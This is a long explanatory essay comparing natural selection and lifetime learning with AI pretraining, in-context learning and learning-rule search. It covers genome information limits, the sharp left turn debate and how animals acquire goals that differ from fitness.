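The bottleneck sometimes improved what the network learned. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner is rewarded for moving forward, ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide along upside down. Networks built by a g-network ran normally, although the compression was only about fivefold. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, these networks did poorly at first but adapted much faster than ordinary networks, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

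Other results fit Zador's idea less well. The compressed networks started with better performance but did not then learn any faster. A genome trained on digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes. With photographs, the network's early layers transferred better to a new task, recognising house numbers, when a g-network generated them than when Shuvaev and colleagues copied them directly. The last layers, however, were worse than random weights.

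Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to networks with memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. A reservoir is a network whose internal connections stay fixed while only its output connections learn. They built theirs from copies of one small module, with 20 to 80 neurons each. The network received a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. In one task, it had to determine whether the last two digits contained an odd number of 1s, then the last three, and so on up to 40. Each time the network mastered the current length, a new module was added to the chain.

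This is the parity problem, which selection cannot solve in Valiant's model because a nearly correct solution gets no reward. Here the growing list of tasks rewards intermediate steps. Once one module computes the answer for two digits, the next only has to combine that answer with one more digit.

Only the links between modules differed along the chain. Hamidi and colleagues either trained these links directly or had a g-network generate them. Two modules of 80 neurons have 6,400 links between them, so direct training needed many more adjustable numbers with each added module, while the g-network hardly grew. The generated links were very similar from one module to the next, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. In small modules, the generated links also withstood random damage better. However, some g-networks took much longer than others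 to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

Both teams used gradient descent to pack ability into a small genome, which makes it hard to argue that only natural selection can do so. Their training procedure isn't biologically realistic, however. Shuvaev and colleagues wrote what the p-network had learned back into its genome, as if a mare's experience could change the genes in her eggs. They acknowledge this and argue that ordinary selection would have a similar overall effect. The tasks were also far simpler than running with a herd, and a human genome would require compression of several hundred thousandfold.

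### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch. By this he means that these parts produce useless outputs at first, much like a network with random weights, and become useful only by learning during life. Genes still set up the learning procedure and the large-scale layout. On his account, inborn behaviour comes mainly from the other 4%, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which also provide the built-in rewards that steer learning.

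Zador's own evidence doesn't clearly rule this out. Monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred faces when they first saw them. Zador takes this as a sign of inborn machinery for faces. But a rough face detector in the brainstem could produce the same preference and draw a young monkey's attention to faces, so that its cortex learns about them. Zador also notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, as one would expect if both run the same general learning procedure. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, which could reflect built-in knowledge of space or just a fast memory system.

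Selection can also shape what animals learn without building in the knowledge itself. When rats feel ill, they readily blame something they tasted hours before, but not a light or a sound. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, argue that selection mainly adjusts how animals learn and what they pay attention to. In their model, a memory strengthens each time the animal encounters something, fades in between, and becomes permanent if it reaches a threshold. If a memory gains 1 unit per encounter, loses 0.1 units per minute and needs 4 units, something the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent in 30 to 40 minutes, whereas something it sees once an hour never does. A small genetic change to the fading rate would alter what the animal remembers throughout its life. Learning can also evolve quickly. Lotem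 and Halpern cite an experiment in which fruit flies became more sensitive to whichever kind of cue had been reliable over 40 generations.

The disagreement affects what training would have to replace. If Byrnes is right, evolution's contribution to the cortex is mostly a good learning procedure, and engineers might be able to write one down. If Zador is right, they would also need a lot of useful starting structure, but his experiments with Shuvaev suggest that training can produce it.

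### How many bits can selection add?

The genome's capacity is only an upper limit, and selection may have filled very little of it. Several researchers have tried to work out how much information selection can add in one generation.

The simplest estimate comes from counting survivors. If each pair of parents has four young and two survive, selection picks half of them, which provides 1 bit of information per generation. Worden's general formula for a pair with N offspring is log₂(N/2) bits, so 16 offspring would allow 3. Those bits are shared among everything that selection improves, including the immune system, legs and digestion. For illustration, Worden assigns the brain a tenth of a bit per generation. Over an estimated 100 million generations, that comes to 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte.

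Sexual reproduction may increase the amount of information that evolution could have put into the brain. As Worden reports, the physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 that a population without recombination gains about 1 bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain about √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. In MacKay's model, each position in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose the genome has 100 million positions, set at random. Fitness then has a standard deviation of 5,000, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 4,000 good positions in one generation. Recombination shuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain.

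Worden rejects MacKay's argument because it adds up the effects of genes as if they were independent. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and neurons are useless if they connect to the wrong partners. Worden considers a 40-bit innovation that arrives in ten stages of 4 bits each. If each stage raises fitness by 2%, it takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the ten stages take about 1,300 generations and selection gains only about 0.03 bits per generation.

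He is right that the effects of many genes don't simply add up, but his example assumes that the ten stages must happen one after another. In a sexual population, variants that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time, which accounts for the speed MacKay describes. Many real traits also depend on many genes with small effects that roughly add up. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* relied on the simpler limit, but its addendum reports that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population failed to match that limit.

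Researchers disagree even about what to count. The geneticist Motoo Kimura held that selection creates log₂(1/p) bits when a variant with starting frequency p spreads to the whole population. If one animal in 1,024 carried the variant at the start, its spread would create 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) reasonably objects that if there are only two variants, selection has settled a yes-or-no question, which can't provide more than 1 bit.

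Hledík and colleagues offer a more careful definition, which measures how much the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes differ with and without selection. If selection fully determines n base pairs that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits. It can also add a small fraction of a bit at each of many positions. In one of their simulations, 1,000 positions in the genome held about 88 bits in total, an average of less than a tenth of a bit each.

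They prove that the information gained per generation is at most

k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are, and is zero if all have the same chance. With a population of 10,000 and a C of only 0.03, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, selection could then accumulate up to 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold.

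Selection comes near this limit only when it is weak. If selection is so strong that a single animal's variant takes over the population in one generation, every one of the N parents has to carry that variant, so selection in effect makes the same choice N times. Weak selection changes the odds only a little in each generation, and far less of its effect is wasted.

Hledík and colleagues say that a gain of 600 million bits in a million generations is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Still, at that rate selection would fill the genome in 10 million generations, a tenth of Worden's estimate for animals with brains, so the theory gives no firm limit below the genome's capacity. Evolution could have contributed about a megabyte or hundreds of megabytes to the design of the human brain, and either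 amount would fit easily into the weights of a small language model.

Even a few bits from evolution can matter enormously if they set up a good learning procedure. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction fits in one sentence, but carrying it out produces a very strong player.

### Evolution's computing bill

One can also argue for evolution's special contribution by counting computation instead of bits. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how many calculations all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She multiplied roughly 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and by 10^4 operations per second per animal, a low rate because most of the animals were tiny. This gives about 10^41 operations. As of September 2025, the largest published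 estimate for training an AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times larger.

Cotra's total covers everything that worms and insects computed while crawling, feeding and escaping, but selection depended only on how many descendants each animal left. Even if the human genome held as much information as it could, all of it about the brain, evolution would have used more than 10^31 operations for every bit it stored. The total therefore doesn't show that brains contain 200 trillion times more than a trained network does.

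Most of the animals in the total were not our ancestors either, and selection often favoured hardiness or fast breeding over intelligence. Blind mutation is also an inefficient way to search, as the earlier example with a million weights showed. The ratio therefore mainly measures how inefficient evolution's search was. Cotra used the figure as a high estimate of the computation needed to produce human-level AI, not as a measure of what brains contain.

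Even 10^41 could be too low an estimate of the computation needed to evolve intelligence. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss an observation selection effect: only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how hard it was. If intelligence evolved on just one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there. Repeating the process from scratch might then take a billion times as much computation as their own history did.

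Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that this effect distorts less. Crows and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would be here to ask the question even if they hadn't. Their existence suggests that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps, which crows, octopuses and humans share.

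All this concerns how hard it is for blind evolution to produce intelligence. Training may not be as hard, because engineers can start from ideas and data that intelligent people have already produced.

### Why does a child need so few words?

Perhaps the best remaining evidence for a special inheritance is how little data children need. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. Zador makes a similar comparison for vision. One system for answering questions about images trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. To match that, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year.

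Zador suggests that inborn circuits in the brain's language areas may provide a scaffold on which children quickly build the grammar and vocabulary of their own language. Yet selection had little time to build much that is specific to language, because the human brain's rapid growth took only about 2 million years. With 20-year generations and Worden's rate of a tenth of a bit per generation, selection would have added about 10,000 bits in that time, or just over a kilobyte. Worden's rate may be far too low, but Zador reaches a similar view on other grounds, as he sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If they are right, children mostly inherit a very good way of learning, which other mammals largely share, plus some additions for language.

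The gap in data also has causes unrelated to genes. Children see, touch and act on the things that people talk about, and the people around them respond to what they say. Language models learn far more than any 13-year-old knows, including law, programming and dozens of languages, and much of their training text goes toward this knowledge rather than toward learning to use language.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how far better methods can close the gap between the amount of language that children and models need to learn from. Participants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning models in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, which covered grammar and some language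 understanding. Natural selection had not prepared these networks for language, so a good part of the gap must come from how developers usually train models and what they train them for.

The winners still did not learn as a child does. They went over the same text many times, and in the 2024 round the organisers found that a model's score was strongly related to the amount of computation used to train it. For 2025 they therefore limited participants to ten passes through the data. Adding pictures did not help much either, and no 2024 entry in the text-and-image category beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that children learn so fast simply because they can see what people are talking about, although captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone names it.

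## Which part of an AI's training corresponds to evolution?

Comparing the words a child hears with the text a language model trains on assumes that training corresponds to childhood. But evolution shaped the child's brain before birth, whereas a model starts with random weights. If part of the model's training corresponds to evolution, models may not learn as slowly as the comparison suggests.

People have compared at least four parts of AI development to evolution. Each comparison involves an outer loop, a slow process that shapes a learner, and an inner loop, the faster learning that the learner then does. In nature, selection is the outer loop and lifetime learning is the inner loop. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) roughly estimates the difference in speed. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation,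 while selection changes the mix of genes once.

| In evolution's place | In lifetime learning's place | What the outer loop stores | What the next learner inherits | Who sets the objective | How much faster the inner loop is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (in nature) | An animal's own learning | Gene variants | A genome, without the parents' learning | Nobody | About a billion brain updates per generation |
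| Pretraining | Later training, such as reinforcement learning | Weights | All the weights | Developers | No faster, since both adjust the weights by gradient descent |
| All training of the weights | In-context learning | Weights | All the weights, without anything learned in context | Developers | Much faster, since a few examples can be enough |
| Engineers' design work | All training of the weights | Code and settings | The code, usually without the old weights | Engineers | Much faster, with many updates per design |
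| Automated search for learning rules | Training of separate agents | A learning rule | The rule, without the agents' learning | Researchers | Somewhat faster (one earlier method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop) |

### Pretraining

Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution because it gives a network a starting point, as evolution gives one to an animal. He told Patel that early in his time at OpenAI he tried to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys and clicks more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it cannot learn. Developers can now train such agents because they start from a pretrained language model. On this view, reinforcement learning after pretraining corresponds roughly to an animal's learning after birth, although Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills and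 not for solving problems.

Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. He took the point from a conversation with Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who denies that language models have goals. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the network picks up knowledge from the internet and also develops internal circuits for general skills such as in-context learning. He suspects that the knowledge hinders models, because they rely on it too much and struggle with tasks unlike anything online. He would like researchers to remove some of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

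Karpathy's answer seems right, and animals too inherit a mix of specific behaviors and abilities to learn. Deer mice, for example, inherit a particular way of digging burrows, not just an ability to learn to dig. Another problem with his comparison is that an animal's genome stays separate from what the animal learns, while reinforcement learning starts with all the weights that pretraining produced and keeps changing them, so nothing in the resulting model separates what it inherited from what it learned.

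### All training of the weights

The separation returns if all training counts as evolution and in-context learning counts as lifetime learning. In the 2021 post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says that perhaps the most explicit discussion of training as an outer loop like evolution is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Patel told Karpathy that gradient descent gives a model the ability to learn in context, much as evolution gave people the ability to learn during their lives.

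The fixed weights of a finished model then correspond to an animal's genome. What the model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, as what an animal learns is lost when the animal dies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss. A user can save the conversation and paste it into a new one, which is a little like leaving written records for later generations.

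Patel estimated that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores 35 million times as much information per token in a conversation as per token of training data. Its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits for each token it trained on, but it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in a conversation.

That figure greatly overstates how much the model learns in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so recording which one appeared takes only 17 bits. The model can recalculate everything else in those 320 kilobytes from the text and its weights. Counted this way, the difference is a factor of a few hundred. It is more helpful to say, as Karpathy does, that a model has only a "hazy recollection" of its training text but has the conversation in its working memory.

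What the model inherits still doesn't look much like a genome. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that in-context learning works when a model already has enough knowledge to generalise from a few examples. A model that learns an invented dialect from three sentences draws on extensive knowledge of languages, so it is more like an adult learning a new card game than a foal learning its way around a paddock.

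### Does training produce a way of learning?

In-context learning is a good counterpart to lifetime learning only if the model has a general procedure for learning from examples. Otherwise, the model may just be recognising a familiar task. Researchers have mostly studied this question in small networks with simple problems, such as fitting a straight line.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They gave the networks pairs of numbers, x and y, that followed an unknown rule, and trained them to predict y for a new x. They also worked out how one layer of a simplified transformer could carry out one step of gradient descent.

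Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3, and the rule has the form y = wx. Gradient descent can start from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, using half the summed squared error as the loss. After one step, w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for the new x is 3.

A transformer can get the same answer without calculating w or changing its own weights. It uses attention, an operation that combines information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies the new x by each earlier x and uses the results to weight the y values, which gives 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3. A second layer can do the same with the remaining errors and reach 4.5. A third reaches 5.25, and further layers approach the right answer, 6.

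Von Oswald and colleagues found strong evidence that transformers trained on such problems develop this design, and that deeper ones develop a faster version. Patel had said that in-context learning was not gradient descent when Karpathy told him that it might run a small gradient descent loop inside the network. Karpathy seems to have had von Oswald's work in mind.

Later work supports the idea that these networks learn a procedure, but researchers disagree about which one. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best version of a simplified transformer takes one step of gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by a matrix fitted to the problems it trained on. Lande's equation similarly multiplies a gradient by a table of genetic variation. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues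 that transformers use a second-order method, which also takes into account how the slopes change. In the example above, the simplest such method would reach 6 in one step.

Chatbots read text from left to right, so according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, the gradient descent design has to work through the examples in order with a step size that never shrinks. It may therefore never settle on the best answer.

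Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. They consider models that produce better outputs after seeing their own earlier outputs with scores. They prove that attention can weight the earlier outputs by their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning method does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

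So training can produce a learning procedure that no engineer wrote, at least in small networks. This is the best reason to compare training with evolution. Most of these results concern lists of numbers, so it is much less clear what large models do when they learn from ordinary text. *Nested Learning* (2025) also points out that researchers have concentrated on transformers that predict the next token and paid much less attention to in-context learning in general.

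### Engineers

Byrnes compares evolution to the people who write the training code. In his comparison, the code for training a game-playing program corresponds to the genome, running the training corresponds to lifetime learning, and the trained program corresponds to an adult. Pope's view is similar. *A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises him as saying that training is more like a single continuous lifetime.

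Byrnes expects engineers, not an automated search, to design the learning algorithms of future AI. Automated search, Byrnes argues, works well for programs that run quickly and are extremely complicated. Gradient descent is a good way to make a program that recognises trucks, for example, because the program runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture countless details of shape and colour. But a learning algorithm can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so nobody can test millions of them, and it relies on fairly simple principles that people can work out. Byrnes adds that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from birds but did not run anything like evolution to design their aircraft.

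Comparing the revision of training code to evolution works well for inheritance. Training code, like a genome, is tiny compared with what it produces, and developers usually train a new model from scratch with improved code. The comparison works less well for objectives, because engineers have a goal in mind for a design and natural selection does not. Engineers can also work out why a model failed and fix the part responsible.

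In-context learning doesn't fit this comparison easily. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm, and that an automated search produced it. But he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level intelligence. He argues that a person thinking about a hard question keeps changing their brain and can use what they worked out a minute ago, whereas GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers.

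### Automated search for learning rules

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh, Hessel and colleagues, called it an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to some of the basic concepts of reinforcement learning.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that a search had found a rule, DiscoRL, that matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. The rule is itself a neural network, which determines how an agent should change after it acts and receives rewards. The search worked as follows:

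1. Give the rule network random weights, so that it starts out as a random way of learning.
2. Let a large population of agents play different games and update themselves with this rule.
3. Estimate how well the agents perform, and calculate how to change the rule network so that they would perform better.
4. Change the rule network accordingly and repeat.

The researchers then used the finished rule to train new agents. A rule found by searching on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar games with very different images and controls, and for agents much larger than those in the search. Searches that used more games, and more varied ones, produced better rules. The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these anticipated large rewards.

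This is the closest of the four comparisons to evolution. A new agent inherits a way of learning but none of the knowledge that earlier agents gained, as a foal inherits a genome but not its mother's memories. The search also improved the learning rule according to how well whole agents performed with it. But researchers chose the games and the measure of success, and the search followed a gradient instead of using mutation and selection.

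The gap in speed between the inner and outer loops is also much smaller than in nature. Pope mentions an earlier method that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one. Other researchers then removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

DiscoRL weakens Byrnes's case, which relied partly on the fact that no automated search he knew of had led to state-of-the-art results. However, people still designed the agents and the search framework. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that it is becoming more popular to learn algorithms from data, but that the different methods had hardly been compared. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future, so the comparison with evolution fits a possible direction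 for AI better than it fits today's chatbots.

### Why human progress suddenly sped up

The choice of comparison affects what people expect from AI. Humans had much the same brains 100,000 years ago as they have now, yet most of their technology is very recent. Some AI safety researchers expect a similar jump in AI capabilities once training produces an inner learner that improves much faster than training can improve it. They call this a "sharp left turn" and worry that safety measures would not keep up.

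Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that is missing from AI training. In most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass on knowledge through culture. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a person learns, that is the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates per generation, compared with one from selection. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

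This estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, but it may be worth much less. In the earlier example based on Hledík and colleagues, selection could add at most 600 bits per generation. If it adds that much and a brain update adds one bit, culture is only about 200 times faster. That is still a huge difference, so Pope's explanation of the human jump doesn't depend on the exact figure.

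Gradient descent does not discard learning in this way, because each update builds on the weights left by earlier ones. Pope therefore sees no billionfold store of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start using. He acknowledges that developers train each new model from scratch, but each leading model also uses far more computation than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computation from earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

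The argument is weaker if in-context learning is the right counterpart to lifetime learning, because models lose what they learn in each conversation. A good way to collect what millions of copies learn could then produce a smaller version of the jump that culture produced. Developers can already do some of this by training new models on saved conversations.

Pope thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly for other reasons. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or gather new data that gives them useful abilities. He expects either to cause a less abrupt jump than culture did, and thinks researchers could study the risks in advance by experimenting on existing systems.

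*A lens on the sharp left turn* cites Byrnes for reasons not to give up the analogy entirely. In his 2025 reply, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions, but he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Besides passing on ideas, people have to judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside.

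Byrnes thought the publicly available models of the time could absorb and pass on human ideas but could not build on their own conclusions in this open-ended way. They did not retain what they worked out in a conversation, and their training remained partly tied to what people already knew. If a new kind of training gave AI this ability, progress could speed up sharply, even though gradient descent had never discarded any learning. Byrnes thought the transition would probably be more gradual than a single training run.

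Byrnes also imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and comes back today. The designer would be astonished at what humans had built, and even more astonished after another 100,000 years. Byrnes uses this to argue that the rise of humans was more than a one-time switch from having no science to having some.

Pope is right that the loss of each generation's learning is a special feature of evolution, but Byrnes's reply doesn't depend on the same loss happening in AI. Their disagreement is now mostly about whether AI systems can judge and build on their own ideas. Researchers can test this on the systems themselves, and the results would be much better evidence than human prehistory.

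Culture also makes it harder to say which part of training corresponds to evolution. Pretraining on human writing gives language models a large share of what human culture has produced. Karpathy calls them "ghosts" because they come from imitating people and not from evolution. Children get some of this culture from parents, schools and books, in addition to their genes and their own experience.

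Early humans had to build up this cultural inheritance from almost nothing. Byrnes points out that sharing ideas and listening to them were each pointless without the other. AI developers don't face this problem, because their models can learn abilities that took people thousands of years of culture to develop, without first going through the evolution that made culture possible.

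## Where do animals' goals come from?

Evolution has no goals, but it produced animals that want food, safety, mates and, in many social species, status. Selection favoured brain circuits that signal reward or punishment. Each animal then learns during its lifetime to seek whatever triggers the reward signals and avoid whatever triggers the punishment signals.

The human taste for sugar probably evolved because ripe fruit is sweet and full of energy. Ancestors whose brains treated sweetness as a reward ate more fruit and left more descendants on average. Those descendants inherited a connection between taste receptors on the tongue and a reward signal in the brain. A young animal still has to learn what fruit looks like and where it grows, because the connection doesn't contain that information. The sweet taste helps it learn by reinforcing whatever it did just before.

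Animals also learn new goals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call a built-in reward such as sweetness a primary reward, and explain that things that predict a primary reward come to act as rewards too. A horse that regularly gets oats from a bucket soon runs toward the sound of the bucket. If the owner starts putting the bucket by another gate, the horse learns to go there instead, so reaching the bucket is a goal by the working definition. The horse inherited the reward signal that the taste of oats sets off, but it can't have inherited this goal, because its ancestors never saw the bucket.

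Human goals can be much further removed from anything in the genome. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt, which combines built-in drives with what a person has learned about money. He also suggests, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human brainstem rewards high social status. Because of these different rewards, two broadly similar learning systems would end up pursuing very different things.

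### Why no animal inherited a wish for fitness

None of these goals is fitness itself. Contraception is the standard example. For most of human history sex often led to children, so a desire for sex and an attachment to babies raised fitness even if people had no desire for descendants as such. Couples who use contraception satisfy the desire for sex without having a child. Many people do want children, but hardly anyone pursues fitness for its own sake, for instance by donating as much sperm or as many eggs as clinics will accept.

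People's taste for sugar also no longer matches what improves their fitness. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that people still have a drive to eat calorie-dense food, although processed sugar is now abundant and contributes to obesity. Similarly, caribou still time their migration by the length of the day, but temperature determines when the plants they eat grow, so the two no longer coincide as the climate warms.

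Using contraception to have fewer children doesn't by itself show a gap between people's motives and genetic fitness. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that people limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and that family size has long varied with the economic value of children. Having fewer children can even raise fitness if more of them survive. The gap is clearer when people could easily raise more children but don't want to.

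Our ancestors didn't inherit a wish to leave as many descendants as possible, partly because learning needs quick feedback. A foal that finds the teat tastes milk within seconds. If grandchildren were its only reward, that reward would come years later, after millions of actions, with no indication of which ones had helped.

To make an animal want many descendants, genes would also have to connect a reward to something in its brain that represents having them. Genes can connect a reward to a taste receptor because the receptor does the same job in every member of the species. But "having many descendants" is an abstract idea that an animal would have to learn, and most animals never could. Byrnes thinks the same problem arises even for the dark, growing shape that frightens mice. Each mouse's experience determines which neurons in its visual cortex represent that shape, so genes can't wire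 those neurons to an escape reaction. He thinks mice instead rely on a separate, inborn detector in the brainstem. No such detector could recognize fitness, because fitness has no characteristic look or taste.

Even an ancestor who somehow had the concept of fitness would have had to work out that eating fruit raises it and eating rotten meat lowers it. Pleasure and disgust lead animals to eat the right things without any reasoning. Now that some people understand fitness, a desire for it could in principle spread, but the concept has existed for only a few generations.

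### Creatures that inherit a sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated this combination of inherited rewards and learning. Their creatures lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. The creatures had no fitness score, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) stress in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. A creature that had gathered enough energy reproduced, either by copying its genome with mutations or by mixing it with a neighbour's. The simulation therefore resembled natural selection more closely than do the evolution strategies that engineers use on language models.

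Each genome encoded two small networks. The evaluation network took in what the creature could see and the state of its body, and produced a single number for how good the situation was. Its weights never changed during the creature's life. The action network chose which way to move, and the genome set only its starting weights. A creature learned like this:

1. Use the evaluation network to rate the current situation.
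2. Compare the rating with the one from the previous step.
3. If the rating has gone up, change the action network so that the last move becomes more likely in that kind of situation. If it has gone down, make the move less likely.
4. Choose the next move and repeat.

If a creature steps toward a plant and its evaluation network's rating of its situation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it becomes more likely to approach plants. A creature whose network gave high ratings to being near carnivores would learn to approach them just as readily, and they would probably eat it before it had many offspring. Selection could therefore improve what the creatures learned to seek, even though none of them had any concept of descendants.

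Ackley and Littman compared creatures that had both evolution and learning with creatures that had only one of the two, creatures with fixed random weights, and creatures that moved at random. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest on average before dying out. Populations with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

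The original paper gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran it 4,000 times for each group, stopping every run after 2,000 steps:

| Group | Mean survival | Median survival | Populations still alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
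| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 888 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 844 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 steps | 799 steps | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 766 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 748 steps | 2.3% |

Learning clearly helped, but adding inheritance to learning lengthened survival by only 6%, and creatures with evolution alone did slightly worse than creatures that wandered at random. These runs are weak evidence that an inherited sense of good and bad matters much, at least over 2,000 steps.

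The benefit of inheritance also depended on what kind of brain the creatures had. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than the network populations that both learned and evolved. Adding evolution to the rule lists raised the average by 11%, to 1,277 steps.

Ackley and Littman's longest simulation is more informative about inherited goals. They let one well-adapted population run for millions of steps, which gave selection far more time. In early generations, the genes for rating nearness to food hardly varied between creatures, while the starting weights for approaching food did. Low variation in a gene suggests that selection is removing mutants, so at this stage the creatures apparently depended on an inherited liking for food and learned how to get it.

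Later the pattern reversed, and the creatures approached food from birth while the genes for liking it varied more. A mutation that spoiled the liking did little harm to a creature that went toward food anyway. Biologists call this shift from learned to inborn behaviour the Baldwin effect. This suggests that selection maintains an inherited goal only while behaviour depends on it, although Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

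Learning can work against evolution when the reward leaves out something important. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) gave simulated creatures a reward based only on energy, and as the creatures learned, they lost interest in mating. The researchers solved this by adding a separate reward for mating, which they compared to an orgasm. With both rewards, learning kept a population going in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

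### The best reward differs from fitness

A separate reward for mating seems like a fix for a badly chosen reward. If fitness could be measured at every moment, rewarding the creatures for it directly would seem better. Singh and colleagues tested this idea in a world where they could measure it.

The simulated agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout each life, but the corners differed from one life to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stopped its thirst, which then returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent could not eat while thirsty. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry, and drinking did not directly increase fitness.

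The agent learned by a standard method called Q-learning. For each situation and each possible action, it kept an estimate of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting slightly less. After every step, it updated the estimate for what it had just done:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers were enough to specify a reward function. A computer tried 3,240 sets of four numbers, letting agents live for 75,000 steps with each, and recorded the average fitness. This was the best set:

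| State | Fitness gained per step | Best reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
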